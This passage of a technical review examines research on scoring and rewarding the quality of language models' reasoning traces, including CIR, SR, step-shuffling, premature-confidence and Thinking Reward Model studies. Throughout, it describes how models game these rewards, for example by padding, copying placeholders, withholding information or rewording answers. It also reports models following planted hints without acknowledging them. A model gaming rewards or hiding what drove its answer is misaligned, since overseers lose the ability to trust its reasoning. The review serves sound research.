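|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knew the answer from the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Model works the answer out gradually | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
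| Padding, then the answer at the end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

For the second trace, the four divergences are 0.61, 0.31, 0.05 and 0, which average 0.24. CIR correctly separates it from the first trace. But the third trace gets the highest score, because CIR depends on how late the answer becomes likely and not on what the tokens mean. This hardly matters for measurement if few models write this way, but it matters a lot for training.

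### Handing the trace to another reader

The Stanford team's other score, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the trace. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears word for word. A second model, the verifier, then reads the rest and answers twice, once with the original question and once without it. If the trace is complete, seeing the question should not change the verifier's answer, so SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

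The team used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same results. They describe SR as permissive because a trace can skip necessary steps and still pass. SR also doesn't require the verifier's answer to be correct. An invalid argument, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64, can therefore score well on both SR and CIR.

### What outcome training did to the scores

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises. The reward depended only on the answer. Training made the traces worse on nearly half the tasks by either measure, with CIR falling on 19 and SR on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Traces that were useful at the start tended to stay useful, with a correlation between initial and final scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

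Some traces ended up containing no reasoning at all. The prompt used the placeholder text "reasoning process here" to show the models where to put their reasoning. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model of similar size learned to copy the placeholder and then answer.

The team also trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, direct answering was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate. On tasks where at least one score stayed high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate than the one trained to answer directly. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, since both were low on the tasks where the model could do without its reasoning.

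Outcome rewards raised both scores when the model had a lot to learn, and did so reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The decay may therefore occur mostly on puzzles that a small model can learn to solve with little reasoning.

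### Two remedies

The first remedy was to fine-tune the small model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. The team chose eight tasks with scores near zero, had a stronger model, o3-mini, write clear solutions, and trained the small model on the text of those traces but not on the answers. Without this step, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With only 2 to 8 expert traces, CIR ended between about 0.18 and 0.28 and SR at nearly 0.5. With 512 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.75. Final accuracy also rose from roughly 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets, so the traces probably taught the model to do the tasks as well as to write about them.

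The second remedy was to reward the scores directly:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

The best weights were $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Rewarding one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on outcomes alone. Three repeat runs with a slightly lower weight on CIR gave similar accuracy. A judge model found more concrete steps and calculations in the traces.

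A model could raise its SR without reasoning better by repeating the question inside its trace, because the verifier would then no longer need the original. To test for this, the team built a stricter version of SR that also strips out paraphrases of the question. The stricter score rose too, so this trick is an unlikely explanation for the gains.

A model can still raise SR by writing "half of eight" in place of the answer 4, which the word-for-word deletion won't catch. It can raise CIR by saying nothing useful until the end, as in the third trace above. A more basic weakness of the formula is that, at $\alpha = 1$, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. Each score rose when the other was rewarded, which is some reassurance, since padding would raise CIR without helping a verifier. But a short trace that rewords the answer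 on its last line would raise both scores.

### An outside test of the rewards

In *CRoS* (October 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues at the University of North Carolina tried the same rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They gave the reasoning bonus only for correct answers, which removes the weakness in the formula. Their results for CIR were much worse than the Stanford team's.

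| Reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Right answer with sound reasoning | Admits using a planted hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.9% | 15.3% | 20.2% |
| Outcome only | 43.6% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Outcome and CIR | 35.4% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Outcome and SR | 40.6% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Outcome and step-order score | 44.9% | 19.4% | 34.0% |

The second column relies on a judge model with 8 billion parameters. For the third column, the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Among the cases where the model switched to that answer, they counted how often the hint's influence was acknowledged in the trace.

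Rewarding CIR eliminated the entire gain from outcome training. The traces shrank to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under outcome rewards alone, and a judge model rated 31% of their steps as informative, down from 52%. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to leave out useful information so that its answer would be unstable wherever someone cut the trace.

They also tested the effect of position by inserting a sentence that reveals the answer at different places in a trace and changing nothing else. The score on Early Answering, a metric similar to CIR that checks whether the answer changes when the trace is cut short, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence was.

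This doesn't prove that rewarding CIR always fails. When the same group trained on only one of the two puzzles, the model rewarded for CIR scored 43.4% on the new puzzles, compared with 39.2% for the outcome-only model. With five training puzzles, accuracy was about equal, and the CIR model's traces were sound more often. The test of SR also wasn't an exact replication, because its verifier was a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, a much weaker reader than GPT-4o-mini. All the models in both studies are small, and nearly all the tasks are puzzles. The evidence suggests that the Stanford result is real but fragile, and that rewarding CIR is risky.

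In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if finishing the reasoning changed the decision the model would have made partway through. The bonus did not make decisions depend more on the reasoning, even by the measure it was based on.

Mendi and Bent's explanation also applies to CIR. Cutting a trace removes its content, but it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. When they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than when they cut it. Without its usual reasoning, their model speaks almost every time, so much of the apparent dependence on the trace's content was dependence on having a trace at all. The content still had a modest effect after they controlled for this, but CIR has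 no such control. Mendi and Bent also found that repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison in this area based on one run.

### Shuffling the steps

The last row of the table is Yu and colleagues' own proposal. It leaves every step in the trace and changes only the order. A frozen copy of the original model computes the average log-probability $\ell$ of the answer's tokens after the real trace $s$ and after $M$ shuffled versions $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$:

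$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)}).$$

A trace scores well if shuffling it makes the answer much less likely, because this means the order mattered. Among the correct traces for each question, those with a higher $F$ get a larger reward. Traces stayed long, averaging 1,762 tokens.

The improvement in accuracy is smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. In the main test, with 100 questions per puzzle, the lead over outcome training was 5.0 points, but with 500 it was 1.3. $F$ also misses an obvious kind of good reasoning, such as a proof that checks four independent cases, where every case is necessary but the order makes no difference. And a model could raise $F$ by making its steps refer to one another for no reason.

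The rise in admitted hints, from 18.8% to 34.0%, looks like the best result, but Yu and colleagues also report that the trained model followed hints more often, 21.8% of the time compared with 13.9% after outcome training and 10.6% for the original model. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how often the model followed a hint without admitting it, which rose from about 11% of cases under outcome training to about 14%. The trained model was also less willing to decline unanswerable questions.

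Whether developers should reward such properties at all, when people also read traces as evidence about the model, is a separate dispute.

### Settling on an answer early

CIR is low when a model settles on its answer early, and several groups have studied this directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, asked for an answer several times at each point, and recorded how often it matched the final answer. They called a trace prematurely confident if this share didn't rise steadily along it, meaning that the rank correlation between the share and position in the trace was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, then searched the traces for logical flaws.

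On CSQA, a test of common sense, prematurely confident traces had 0.47 flaws on average and the others had 0.17. The relative gap was much smaller on other tests, with 5.84 against 4.36 on legal reasoning, 2.78 against 2.50 on graduate-level science and 1.14 against 1.05 on multi-step stories. Among correct answers on CSQA, with a slightly higher threshold, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others, so wrong answers don't fully explain the gap.

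The flaw counts may not be fully reliable. The paper's featured example is a question about which idea a man called James would *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour option D, then answered A. If James likes D, then D is the wrong choice, so A is consistent with the reasoning, but Gai and colleagues present it as a contradiction.

Committing to an answer early can also be harmless. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the eventual answer from the internal activity of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the probes with a separate model that could see only the trace so far. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the separate model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the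 two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

A model that can already recall a fact and then writes a page of deliberation wastes tokens, but it hasn't reasoned badly. Stopping generation once the probe was confident cut token use on MMLU by up to 80% at similar accuracy. Penalising early confidence on such questions would reward the model for appearing uncertain about answers it already has.

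Errors don't all come from early commitment either. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model answering questions about pictures had settled on its wrong answer by the middle of the trace in only 33.8% of its reasoning errors.

The signal is much stronger when someone has planted a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models three kinds of shortcut. They stated the answer in a hint, hid it in the question's index number, or trained the model with a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of 5. They then measured how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were after each step. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, a trace that used a shortcut showed more early commitment than one that didn't 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the shortcut. On code the figure was 64% to 77%. GPT-4o, which read the traces,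 was worse at detecting shortcuts than this measure. Two leading reward models also tended to accept the shortcut traces because they sounded plausible.

### Rewarding gradual confidence

Gai and colleagues then trained with a penalty on early confidence, which favours traces in which confidence starts low and builds. Of the rewards in this section, this one has the most encouraging results. On a hard version of Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to hit a target, accuracy was roughly 61%, compared with 19% under ordinary outcome training. The share of flawed traces fell by 48 percentage points. On AIME problems, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right rose by 6.6 points.

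The paper describes the method as needing no external labels, but training measured confidence in the correct answer, which requires an answer key. The method therefore couldn't be applied as it stands to philosophy or strategy.

They attribute the gain to the penalty pushing the model away from early guesses, since some of what it tries instead works. In their account, outcome training without the penalty leads to early guesses because the original model hardly ever writes a trace that builds towards the answer on hard problems, which leaves nothing better to reinforce.

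A model could exploit this reward the same way it can exploit CIR, by holding back anything useful until the end. Accuracy rose so much that this can't be the main thing that happened here. But it is odd that CIR, which also rewards becoming confident late, shortened the traces and lowered accuracy in the North Carolina experiment. The two experiments used different models, tasks and formulas, and nobody seems to have compared the rewards directly.

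### Can a weaker model learn from the trace?

SR uses a capable reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, used weak ones. They collected more than 90,000 traces from 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, science and word puzzles, and gave them in instalments to two small models that had not been trained to reason. If $f(k)$ is the small model's accuracy after seeing the first $k$ of $m$ steps, the trace's *transfer utility* is the average

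$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(k).$$

A trace scores well if the student gets the answer early and keeps it. If the trace skips steps, the student can't get the answer until the end.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 82% of the problems but came 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. The least accurate, a small Nemotron model from Nvidia, solved 49% and came first. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and teachability trade off against each other.

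That conclusion is weakly supported. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.47, and with only 12 models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. DeepSeek-R1 was second on accuracy and third on transfer utility, which doesn't fit the conclusion. The study also has a selection problem, because it used only problems that the teacher had solved. A weak teacher mostly solves easy problems, which the student will find easier too, so the Nemotron model may have come first partly because its problems were the simplest. It came last on a companion measure of how evenly the student's first successes were spread along the trace, as we would expect if the student often needed little help. A better comparison would use only problems that all 12 teachers had solved.

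The researchers did use such a set, with 902 problems, to check whether two existing reward models score teachable traces higher. They found almost no correlation (−0.04) between reward and transfer utility for individual traces. Training on those reward models therefore doesn't specifically reward a policy for writing traces that a weaker reader can use.

No single style of reasoning works best in every case. Models with short, tidy traces tended to rank in the middle or lower on transfer utility, and some of the highest-ranked models were wordy. Rankings on mathematics and science agreed fairly well, but neither matched the ranking on word puzzles. As a training reward, transfer utility would have the usual problem that a model could maximise it by stating the answer in the first line. The companion measure would detect this, but nobody has yet reported training on either measure.

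### Right answers by the wrong method

None of the tests so far checks the method, so a trace can pass them all and still be a bad solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited the method for what they call solution hacking, where a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step that the question was meant to test.

The researchers had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answer contest and research-level questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, producing 3,528 solutions. A panel of three models judged each solution by majority vote, and no model judged its own work. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at contest level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among solutions with answers marked correct, the share flagged ranged from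 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

To check the panel, 21 scientists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, with one scientist per solution. The panel agreed with them 75% of the time, catching 61% of the solutions they called hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues argue that all their figures are lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overcount hacks whenever the true rate was below about 30%, and most of the stronger models could well be in that range. The rise in hacking with difficulty is too steep to be an artefact, but the individual percentages could be too high or too low.

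"Wrong method" also doesn't always mean bad reasoning. In one of the paper's main examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tested primes near there until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation. But a matching product proves the answer, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. Many mathematicians would call the solution sensible and the question badly chosen. The audit is most convincing in cases like a chemistry answer where the model gives a plausible compound from memory and never rules out the alternatives.

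The researchers then told three of the stronger models not to take shortcuts, and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest wording, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived changed little, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly lost answers they had reached by shortcuts and did not start deriving them properly. On contest mathematics, where the problems were easier for the models, one version of the instruction raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%.

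## Training experiments: rewarding length, structure and overall quality

Many of the intervention tests need a second model or extra runs for every trace, but a program can count a trace's tokens, lines or uses of the word "wait" with very little compute. With some help from a language model, it can also count abandoned attempts. Researchers have tried all of these counts as signs of good or bad reasoning.

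### Long traces and wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that under an outcome reward, a right answer gets the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50, so training doesn't discourage long traces. Yet when a model attempts the same question several times, its wrong attempts tend to be longer than its right ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

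Comparing answers to the same question matters because hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a small model's wrong responses contained twice as many "thinking tokens", such as "wait", as its right ones. Longer texts contain more of almost every word, so the count alone doesn't show how densely these words occur, although the paper treats it as evidence of that.

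The most careful study of this kind is *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* by Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025). They had ten models write 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average from every figure so that differences in difficulty could not produce a correlation. Most models were right more often when their traces were shorter. They were also right more often when a smaller share of the trace reviewed earlier work, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics.

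A third measure did better than both. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts. The *failed-step fraction* is

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}.$$

A reasoning trace with 20 steps, 5 of which led to a dead end, has a failed-step fraction (FSF) of 0.25. A lower FSF correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects.

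To find out whether failed steps cause wrong answers, Feng and colleagues first sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest FSF, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on the 2025 AIME. Selection would work just as well if low FSF were only correlated with right answers, so this result does not establish causation, though they describe it as causal evidence. Their second experiment tested causation directly by deleting the failed branches from traces that had gone wrong. Accuracy rose substantially, so failed branches seem to harm the model's later reasoning even after it abandons them.

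FSF would still be a bad training reward by itself. A model that never writes that an approach has failed gets a perfect FSF of zero, much as a model that never updates its beliefs gets a perfect Martingale Score. Feng and colleagues note that a trace can reach a wrong answer with every step marked successful. Rewarding short traces has a similar problem. A model stops writing when it finds a convincing answer and keeps going when it is stuck, so a long trace may be a symptom of being stuck, and forcing the model to stop sooner doesn't help it find the answer.

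Two other measures assess the kind of thinking in a trace. *TRACES* (2026) labels each step by type, such as restating the problem or verifying a result, and finds that the types vary more in wrong traces than in right ones. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the model's internal computation instead. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction after each layer. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of tokens whose prediction doesn't settle until the late layers. Favouring responses with a high ratio matched or beat standard methods based on agreement between answers, with half the compute. A model can't raise the ratio just by adding "wait", but training on the ratio could still teach it to settle its predictions late for no useful reason.

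### Paying for brevity

Developers have reason to reward short traces because every token adds expense and delay. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the simplest method ranks sampled solutions by correctness and length, with short correct answers first. Other methods set a target length in the prompt or adjust the length penalty as accuracy changes.

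Mild length penalties often shorten responses without hurting accuracy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) added a mild length penalty to a reward for accuracy and format, and responses got shorter while accuracy on a set of competition problems held up. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted up to half a point for length on a yes-or-no task about stories, and the model became both more accurate and more concise.

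Even a simple length penalty can work. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut off responses that ran too long. Their models' outputs became over 70% shorter and were more accurate than those of earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy lost in previous work to poor reinforcement learning rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. A cut-off is barely a reasoning score, though, because within the limit only the answer matters.

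Even a small length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a question, of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. If we subtract 0.1 for every 4,000 tokens, the rewards are −0.025, −0.05, −0.075 and −0.1. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give exactly the same advantages. The model therefore learns to stop early on questions it can't yet solve.

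This may explain why training is more stable when the penalty applies only to correct answers, a finding that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes as unexplained. Under that rule, if all four answers are wrong, they all get zero again, so the penalty only has an effect when the model has at least one right answer to shorten.

### Three lines of thinking

If simple scores can help, a computer might find good ones by trial and error. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 small reward programs over five rounds. They tested each program by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with it for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and showed Kimi K2 the results before the next round. Every training run also used three basic rewards for format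 and correct answers.

They ranked the programs by F1, a measure that usually balances two kinds of error. In this set-up F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the best and the three worst of the 50 rewards.

| Added reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (basic rewards only) | 43.8% |
| +3 for at least three lines of thinking, less for fewer | 64.9% |
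| +3 for 100 to 400 characters of thinking, otherwise −1 | 9.4% |
| −1 if the right answer appears in the thinking, otherwise +1 | 5.5% |
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of thinking, less for longer thinking | 3.0% |

The winning reward is so crude that a policy could satisfy it by writing "hmm" on three lines. Ahmadi and colleagues checked for such padding and found that the trained model wrote about six lines on average. Correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The researchers conclude that the model wasn't simply padding.

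That comparison uses only the outputs of one trained model. A policy could add two useless lines to every response and still write more arithmetic when it gets the answer right. A better audit would compare this model's traces with those of the model trained on the basic rewards alone. The cap on the reward is a more convincing explanation for the lack of padding. Once all four responses in a group have three lines, each gets the same +3, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average, so the reward has no further effect.

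The size of the gain is also uncertain. Ahmadi and colleagues counted answers outside the required tags as wrong. When they accepted those answers too, the accuracy of a model trained on the top three rewards together rose from 58.5% to 67.7%. They don't report accuracy under this looser rule for the basic rewards, so some of the 21-point gain could come from better formatting. They also don't report the Llama model's accuracy before training. They chose the best rewards using the same test questions they report results on, although luck in that choice could hardly explain such a large gain.

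A penalty for revealing the answer was meant to stop the model from copying it into the trace, but the model learned to reason without ever writing the right number and then guess the answer. A reward for writing 100 to 400 characters was as large as the reward for a correct answer, and the model learned to write short, unfinished solutions.

The reward for brevity failed for a different reason. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three collapses to penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, but by their own description this reward was given only for correct answers. The final model wrote almost nothing, guessed, and was nearly always wrong. Training got stuck before the model had learned to solve problems. This wasn't reward hacking, because the model hardly ever received the bonus. Restricting a bonus to correct answers therefore removes one danger, but a bonus larger than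 the reward for the answer itself can still ruin training.

### Choosing a score that is hard to fake

Another approach is to reject easily faked scores before training. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, did this for *abductive reasoning* (inferring the best explanation of some observations). They considered seven measures of a trace and judged how relevant each was to the training tasks and how easily a model could inflate it. They rejected backtracking, because a model can fake self-corrections, and uncertainty markers, because it can just add "perhaps". They relied on their own judgement and did not test the measures by training a model on each one.

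They kept two measures. *Evidence coverage* is the share of the observed details that the trace explicitly connects to its explanation. *Directionality* is 1 if the trace reasons from evidence to explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 if it does some of each. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored both. The reward was the plain average

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{direction}}}{3}.$$

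A wrong answer with perfect coverage and direction therefore earns 0.67, while a right answer with neither earns 0.33.

Accuracy still improved. Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 new tasks, including medical questions and debugging. On average, the trained models scored 7.4 points higher than the originals and 2.7 points higher than models trained on correctness alone. They beat the correctness-only models in all 44 combinations of model and task, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the smallest lead was a single question out of 400. The largest gain over an original model was 30.8 points, on murder mysteries, but the two extra rewards contributed only 0.8 points of that and the rest came from rewarding correctness.

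The definition of directionality is odd. The judge's instructions treat it as a "core logical flaw" to assume an explanation and check whether it predicts the observations. But scientists normally test hypotheses this way, and Bayes' theorem also requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. In the paper's showcase trace, the trained model reasons this way when asked why Brad walked away happily from a fountain. It rejects the idea that he wished on a shooting star, because he would then have been looking up at the sky. Another of the seven measures counts such eliminations as good reasoning.

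Salimi and colleagues also report that the traces themselves improved. Coverage rose from 33% to 53% and directionality from 0.21 to 0.60, as we would expect after training on them. They present increases in the other five measures as evidence of better reasoning in general. Two of these, backtracking (up from 0.69 to 1.09 instances per trace) and uncertainty markers (up from 0.87 to 1.37), are measures they had rejected as too easy to inflate. These two increases may be real improvements, since the model wasn't rewarded for either, but counts per trace also go up when traces get longer. A different judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the final scoring, which reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, and Salimi and colleagues call for human evaluation.

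### The Thinking Reward Model

The most ambitious score of this kind tries to capture overall quality. It is the Thinking Reward Model, or TRM, from *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. Zhang and colleagues define quality by four criteria:

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace (macro) | No needless branches, restarts or rechecks | The parts fit together and stay on the problem |
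| Single steps (micro) | No padding or repetition | Each step is valid and consistent with the others |

The organisation of a trace several thousand words long is hard to judge by reading it from start to finish, so they first turn the trace into a graph. They split the text into steps at words such as "so" and "but". A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then goes through the steps in order and decides which earlier steps each one follows from. The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, whose links only run forwards and so never form a loop. A step can have several children, when the reasoning model tries alternatives, and several parents, when it combines results. Finally, they merge each unbroken chain of steps into a single node.

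In one example, a model has to invert the function $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 \ln x - \tfrac{1}{4}x^2$. The graph of its reasoning has ten nodes. One branch checks that an inverse exists, and another rewrites the equation in terms of a known special function. The second branch then splits into two numerical checks, one that rules out a candidate solution and one that confirms the inverse.

To compare two traces on the macro criteria, DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a one-sentence summary of each node, with labels that show how the nodes connect. For the micro criteria, it reads the full text of the steps that lead to the final answer, without the side branches. It judges the pair on each of the four criteria and then gives an overall preference. It does this three times for each order of the traces, because judge models often favour whichever text comes first. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent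 verdicts and no tie.

They also kept only traces with correct answers, because they found that the judge's preferences became inconsistent when it had to compare a careful trace containing one small slip with a bad argument that reached the right answer by luck. The filter still lets lucky arguments through, such as a trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, so the judge still has to detect the invalid step.

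This process produced 103,000 pairs for training, from 64,000 mathematics and science questions and seven models. Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give each trace a single score $t$. They used the Bradley–Terry model, as Ocampo and colleagues did, but with $e^t$ as each trace's strength:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \text{sigmoid}(t_a - t_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t_a - t_b)}}.$$

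The training loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the model's predicted probability that the trace the judge preferred would win. If that trace scores 2 points higher than the other, $P$ is 88% and the loss is 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred trace's score relative to the other's.

### Agreement, selection and training

On held-out pairs, the TRM agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences 88.6% of the time. Two existing process reward models, which score individual steps, agreed 46.3% and 62.5% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3.2 compared the raw traces without the graphs, it agreed with its own earlier labels 78.6% of the time if ties count as errors and 93% if they are excluded. The 93% shows that the judge is consistent with itself, but not that a human expert would agree with it, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the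 labels are reliable. The test is also easier than it sounds, because they had already removed the pairs on which the judge wavered.

Selection provides better evidence because it is checked against the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and kept the one whose trace had the highest TRM score. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. The TRM's scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though it had never seen a wrong answer in training and read only the trace, not the final response.

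The TRM may have learned something fairly simple, since wrong traces tend to be longer and have more abandoned branches, and its criteria penalise needless branches and repetition. The main comparison was with the two process reward models. Comparing it with picking the shortest trace or the most common answer would also have helped show how much the more elaborate score adds.

For training, Zhang and colleagues combined quality with correctness in a *gated reward*:

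$$r = v\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha \cdot \text{sigmoid}(t)\big).$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets how much quality affects the reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.8 and 1 for a right one. Unlike the average in *CEDAR-GRPO*, this reward can never be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

They trained three models for 300 steps with this reward. The table gives average accuracy on five science and general reasoning tests and on five mathematics tests.

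| Model | Tests | Original | Outcome reward | Gated reward with TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 10.4% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| | Mathematics | 14.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 20.3% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| | Mathematics | 34.5% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and general | 22.2% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| | Mathematics | 16.3% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

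The quality reward added 2.0 to 3.9 points in every row. It increased computing time modestly, from 44 to 49 hours on four processors.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the trained models reason better, because their traces won most comparisons with the other models' traces. But DeepSeek-V3.2 judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training pairs. The wins show that the policy learned DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences through the TRM. If DeepSeek-V3.2 favours tidy-looking traces, the policy will have learned to produce them, and the comparison will count that as an improvement.

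Benchmark accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it depends on known answers rather than DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences. One of the ten tests, FrontierScience, has no rule-based marking. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain on the science and general tests falls from 3.2 points to 2.1. So training on the TRM did produce a real improvement, though the evidence for better answers is stronger than the evidence for better reasoning.

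### Does the gate protect accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that the gated reward does not change which policies are optimal. If they are right, developers could reward quality without risking accuracy at the optimum.

For a single answer the gate does what it should, but training raises the average reward over many answers. If a policy has accuracy $A$, and its correct traces have an average quality of $Q$ (on the sigmoid's scale from 0 to 1), its expected reward is

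$$A\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha Q).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a policy with an accuracy of 0.90 and a quality of 0.9 receives a gated reward of 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. A policy with an accuracy of 0.95 and a quality of 0.2 receives only 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798, although it would score higher under an outcome reward. In the extreme case, a policy could lose almost a fifth of its accuracy and still receive a higher gated reward if its quality rose from 0 to 1.

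This trade-off arises only if the model can't answer every question correctly. A model that can would lose reward by getting any of them wrong. Even then the two sets of optimal policies differ, because a clumsy correct solution earns as much outcome reward as an elegant one, while only solutions with the highest quality score maximize the gated reward.

The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a well-known result about *potential-based shaping*. Give each partial trace $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the model for every change in potential as it writes. Ignoring discounting, the payments over a whole trace add up to

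$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All traces for a question start from the same place, so they share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi(s_T)$ is also the same for every finished trace, usually zero, the added rewards can't change which policy is best. In the appendix, however, $\Phi(s_T)$ is the finished trace's quality bonus, which differs between traces and doesn't cancel, as the appendix's equation for the total shows. Setting it to zero would make the theorem apply, but it would also remove the quality bonus from the total, so the reward would no longer favor better traces.

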